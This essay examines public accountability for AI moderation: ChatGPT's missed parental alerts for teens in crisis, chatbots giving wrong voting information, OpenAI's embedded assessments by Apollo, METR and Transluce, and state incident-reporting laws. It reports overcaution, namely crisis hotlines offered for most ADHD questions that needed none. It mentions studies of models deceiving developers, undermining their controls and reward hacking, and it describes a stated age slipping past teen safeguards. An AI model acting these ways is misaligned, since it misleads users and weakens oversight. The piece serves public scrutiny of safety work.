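OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027. If it contains only totals of bans, referrals and ended chats, readers will have the same difficulty with it as with the child-safety count.

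The most valuable addition would be an estimate of missed harm from random samples, with its margin of error, for each major category, such as threats, self-harm and fraud. A combined figure could hide a terrible result for a rare harm. OpenAI could also give the number of active users, the share of bans that a second reviewer would reverse, and how long it takes for someone to read a flagged conversation. The typical delay isn't enough, since the slowest tenth of cases may include the most dangerous. For referrals to the police, readers would need to know which countries were involved and what happened afterwards, as far as the police will tell the company.

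The report should also give the date of every change to the criteria and classifiers. To measure the effect of a change, OpenAI could run the previous period's classifier on a sample of new traffic. If the old classifier finds about as much harm as before and the new one finds twice as much, better detection probably explains most of the increase.

The risk of helping people evade detection is a good reason to withhold thresholds and descriptions of particular signals, but a much weaker reason to withhold a six-month average for a whole category. An attacker would learn little from that average about how to word the next message.

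### The parental alerts that did not arrive

Outside testers can measure exactly how long a safeguard takes to respond, which an operator usually can't do. The testers write the dangerous message themselves, so they know when they sent it.

*ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute at the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT's parental alerts. Testers linked each new account to a parent's account, then played four teenagers in crisis, including a 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the crisis was explicit from the first few exchanges. OpenAI aims to alert a parent within an hour, but no alert arrived.

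After reviewing a draft, OpenAI said that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it updated a help page to say so. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

The reply weakens the evidence from the recently linked accounts, although a parent who linked an account because of a sudden worry would have faced the same delay without knowing it. The other accounts are harder to explain. The assessment doesn't give their number, but if there were six, and the system normally alerted parents in half of such cases, the chance of it failing in all six would be under 2%. Because the accounts all had short histories and used similar scripts, even this would be evidence only about new accounts, not about every teenager.

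The institute's longer tests triggered only four alerts. Before the mode for teenagers launched in August, testers ran 990 prompts on one account over several weeks. Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 541 of these called for crisis resources. Two alerts arrived, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, testers ran 450 prompts on another account, 251 of which called for crisis resources. Two more alerts arrived, both within an hour of testing on those subjects.

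Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on an account's history rather than the severity of what a teenager writes. The results fit this conclusion, but four alerts are too few to establish it. Trained reviewers help decide when OpenAI alerts a parent, so a review backlog could also explain the slow alerts. The faster alerts after the launch are modestly encouraging.

The institute also compared ChatGPT's own replies before and after the launch, using 201 prompts that called for crisis resources. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23% overall and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, while the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that didn't need them. The institute found that ChatGPT generally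 did not facilitate self-harm or disordered eating, and its clinicians judged much of the advice sound. Its rating of "Unacceptable Risk" largely reflects the failure to reliably connect teenagers with people who could help.

Some teenagers may never get these protections. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and ran about 1,000 prompts over seven days. In the prompts, they mentioned middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teenage mode. OpenAI's October limits on weapons information for teenagers also depend on identifying teenage users.

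Parents are unlikely to discover any of this. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents would take the announcement to mean "this chatbot will tell you if your kid is in trouble." Parents who believe that may assume nothing is wrong when they don't get an alert.

### Wrong answers about voting

When a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, it doesn't break any rule that a typical moderation classifier enforces. The voter may not complain either, because they don't know the date is wrong. To find such errors, someone has to compare the chatbot's answers with official information.

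Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned such a comparison before the November 2026 US midterm elections. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports that the project had analyzed 151,872 answers about 63 closely contested races. The answers came from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. The testers found significant gaps between answers in English and in Spanish.

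Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in the October data were wrong or out of date. About 5.9% of answers had mistakes that might make someone miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In one case, the registration deadlines Claude gave for a Michigan district were later than the real ones.

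Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. The testers said they got comparable results on the web. McQue (2026) reported both positions for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

Anthropic's point is reasonable in principle. The banner it added before the 2024 election appeared in its own product and did not change the model, so a test through the developer interface could have missed it. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* had already noted in 2024 that it was unclear whether the companies' election promises covered developer interfaces. But if the safeguards are absent from those interfaces, people who use Claude through another company's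 product may go without them. The comparable results on the web suggest that Claude's own website had a problem too. Asking both versions the same questions on the same day, and grading the answers without knowing which version produced them, would show how much the interface mattered.

OpenAI also disputed parts of the findings. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on October 20 that ChatGPT now used voting information that the organization Democracy Works compiles with election officials. An average for October may mix answers from before and after this change. Earlier tests suggest that the wider problem had lasted for some time. *AI and Elections*, by the organization States United, collected 899 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI between September 2025 and February 2026 and found that they directed voters to official sources inconsistently.

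### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside testers can show that an alert failed, but they need access to the company's records to tell whether a classifier missed the message or a reviewer was late. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced embedded assessments, in which staff from four outside organizations work within the company for a limited time.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing or internal use, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehavior that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has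 six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire, which analyzes models' internal activity, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the assessors may see unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, depending on the task. However, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment for the work and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

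Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company. Apollo's agreement doesn't let OpenAI demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. This delay makes sense for a dangerous flaw, but it also means the public may first hear of a problem after the company has a solution.

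If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes to Transluce's contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go directly to the committee, which receives the unredacted report. The committee is meant to be independent of OpenAI's management, but it belongs to the foundation that oversees the company, so no outside body makes the final decision. An assessor that loses a dispute can say publicly that the restrictions affected its conclusions.

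The arrangement falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised independent evaluators in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

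GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. Assessors can learn a good deal about one set of tests in a six-week visit, but the company may change its models and safeguards soon afterward.

The bigger limitation for moderation is that, according to OpenAI, these first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they won't determine how many suicidal users its reviewers fail to reach or how many bans are mistaken. The same arrangement could work well for those questions, with an assessor choosing a random sample of unflagged conversations, supervising its review on OpenAI's computers and publishing only the totals. Outsiders would have some reason to trust the estimate, and the conversations would never leave the company.

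### Reporting and audit duties in three states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to make some disclosures, including reporting certain incidents to the state. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. The Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year.

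California's law is about catastrophic risks, which it defines as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. One such kind is expert-level help with a biological weapon, so a classifier failure that led to a mass-casualty attack with such a weapon could count. Most moderation failures do not meet the definition. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, in which eight people were murdered, does not appear to meet it, and neither does a missed parental alert or a wrong voting deadline.

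OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise concentrates on catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act. An auditor who checked only compliance with such a framework could find that the company had followed it fully without examining any bans or police referrals. OpenAI voluntarily discloses some other problems. In September 2026, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a process for publishing cases of unexpected or concerning model behavior, along with six reports. That process doesn't cover failures of human review, such as a reviewer reading a conversation too late.

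Lawsuits have revealed details that none of these duties would have required companies to disclose. Because OpenAI had to defend itself in court, the public learned how often ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests.
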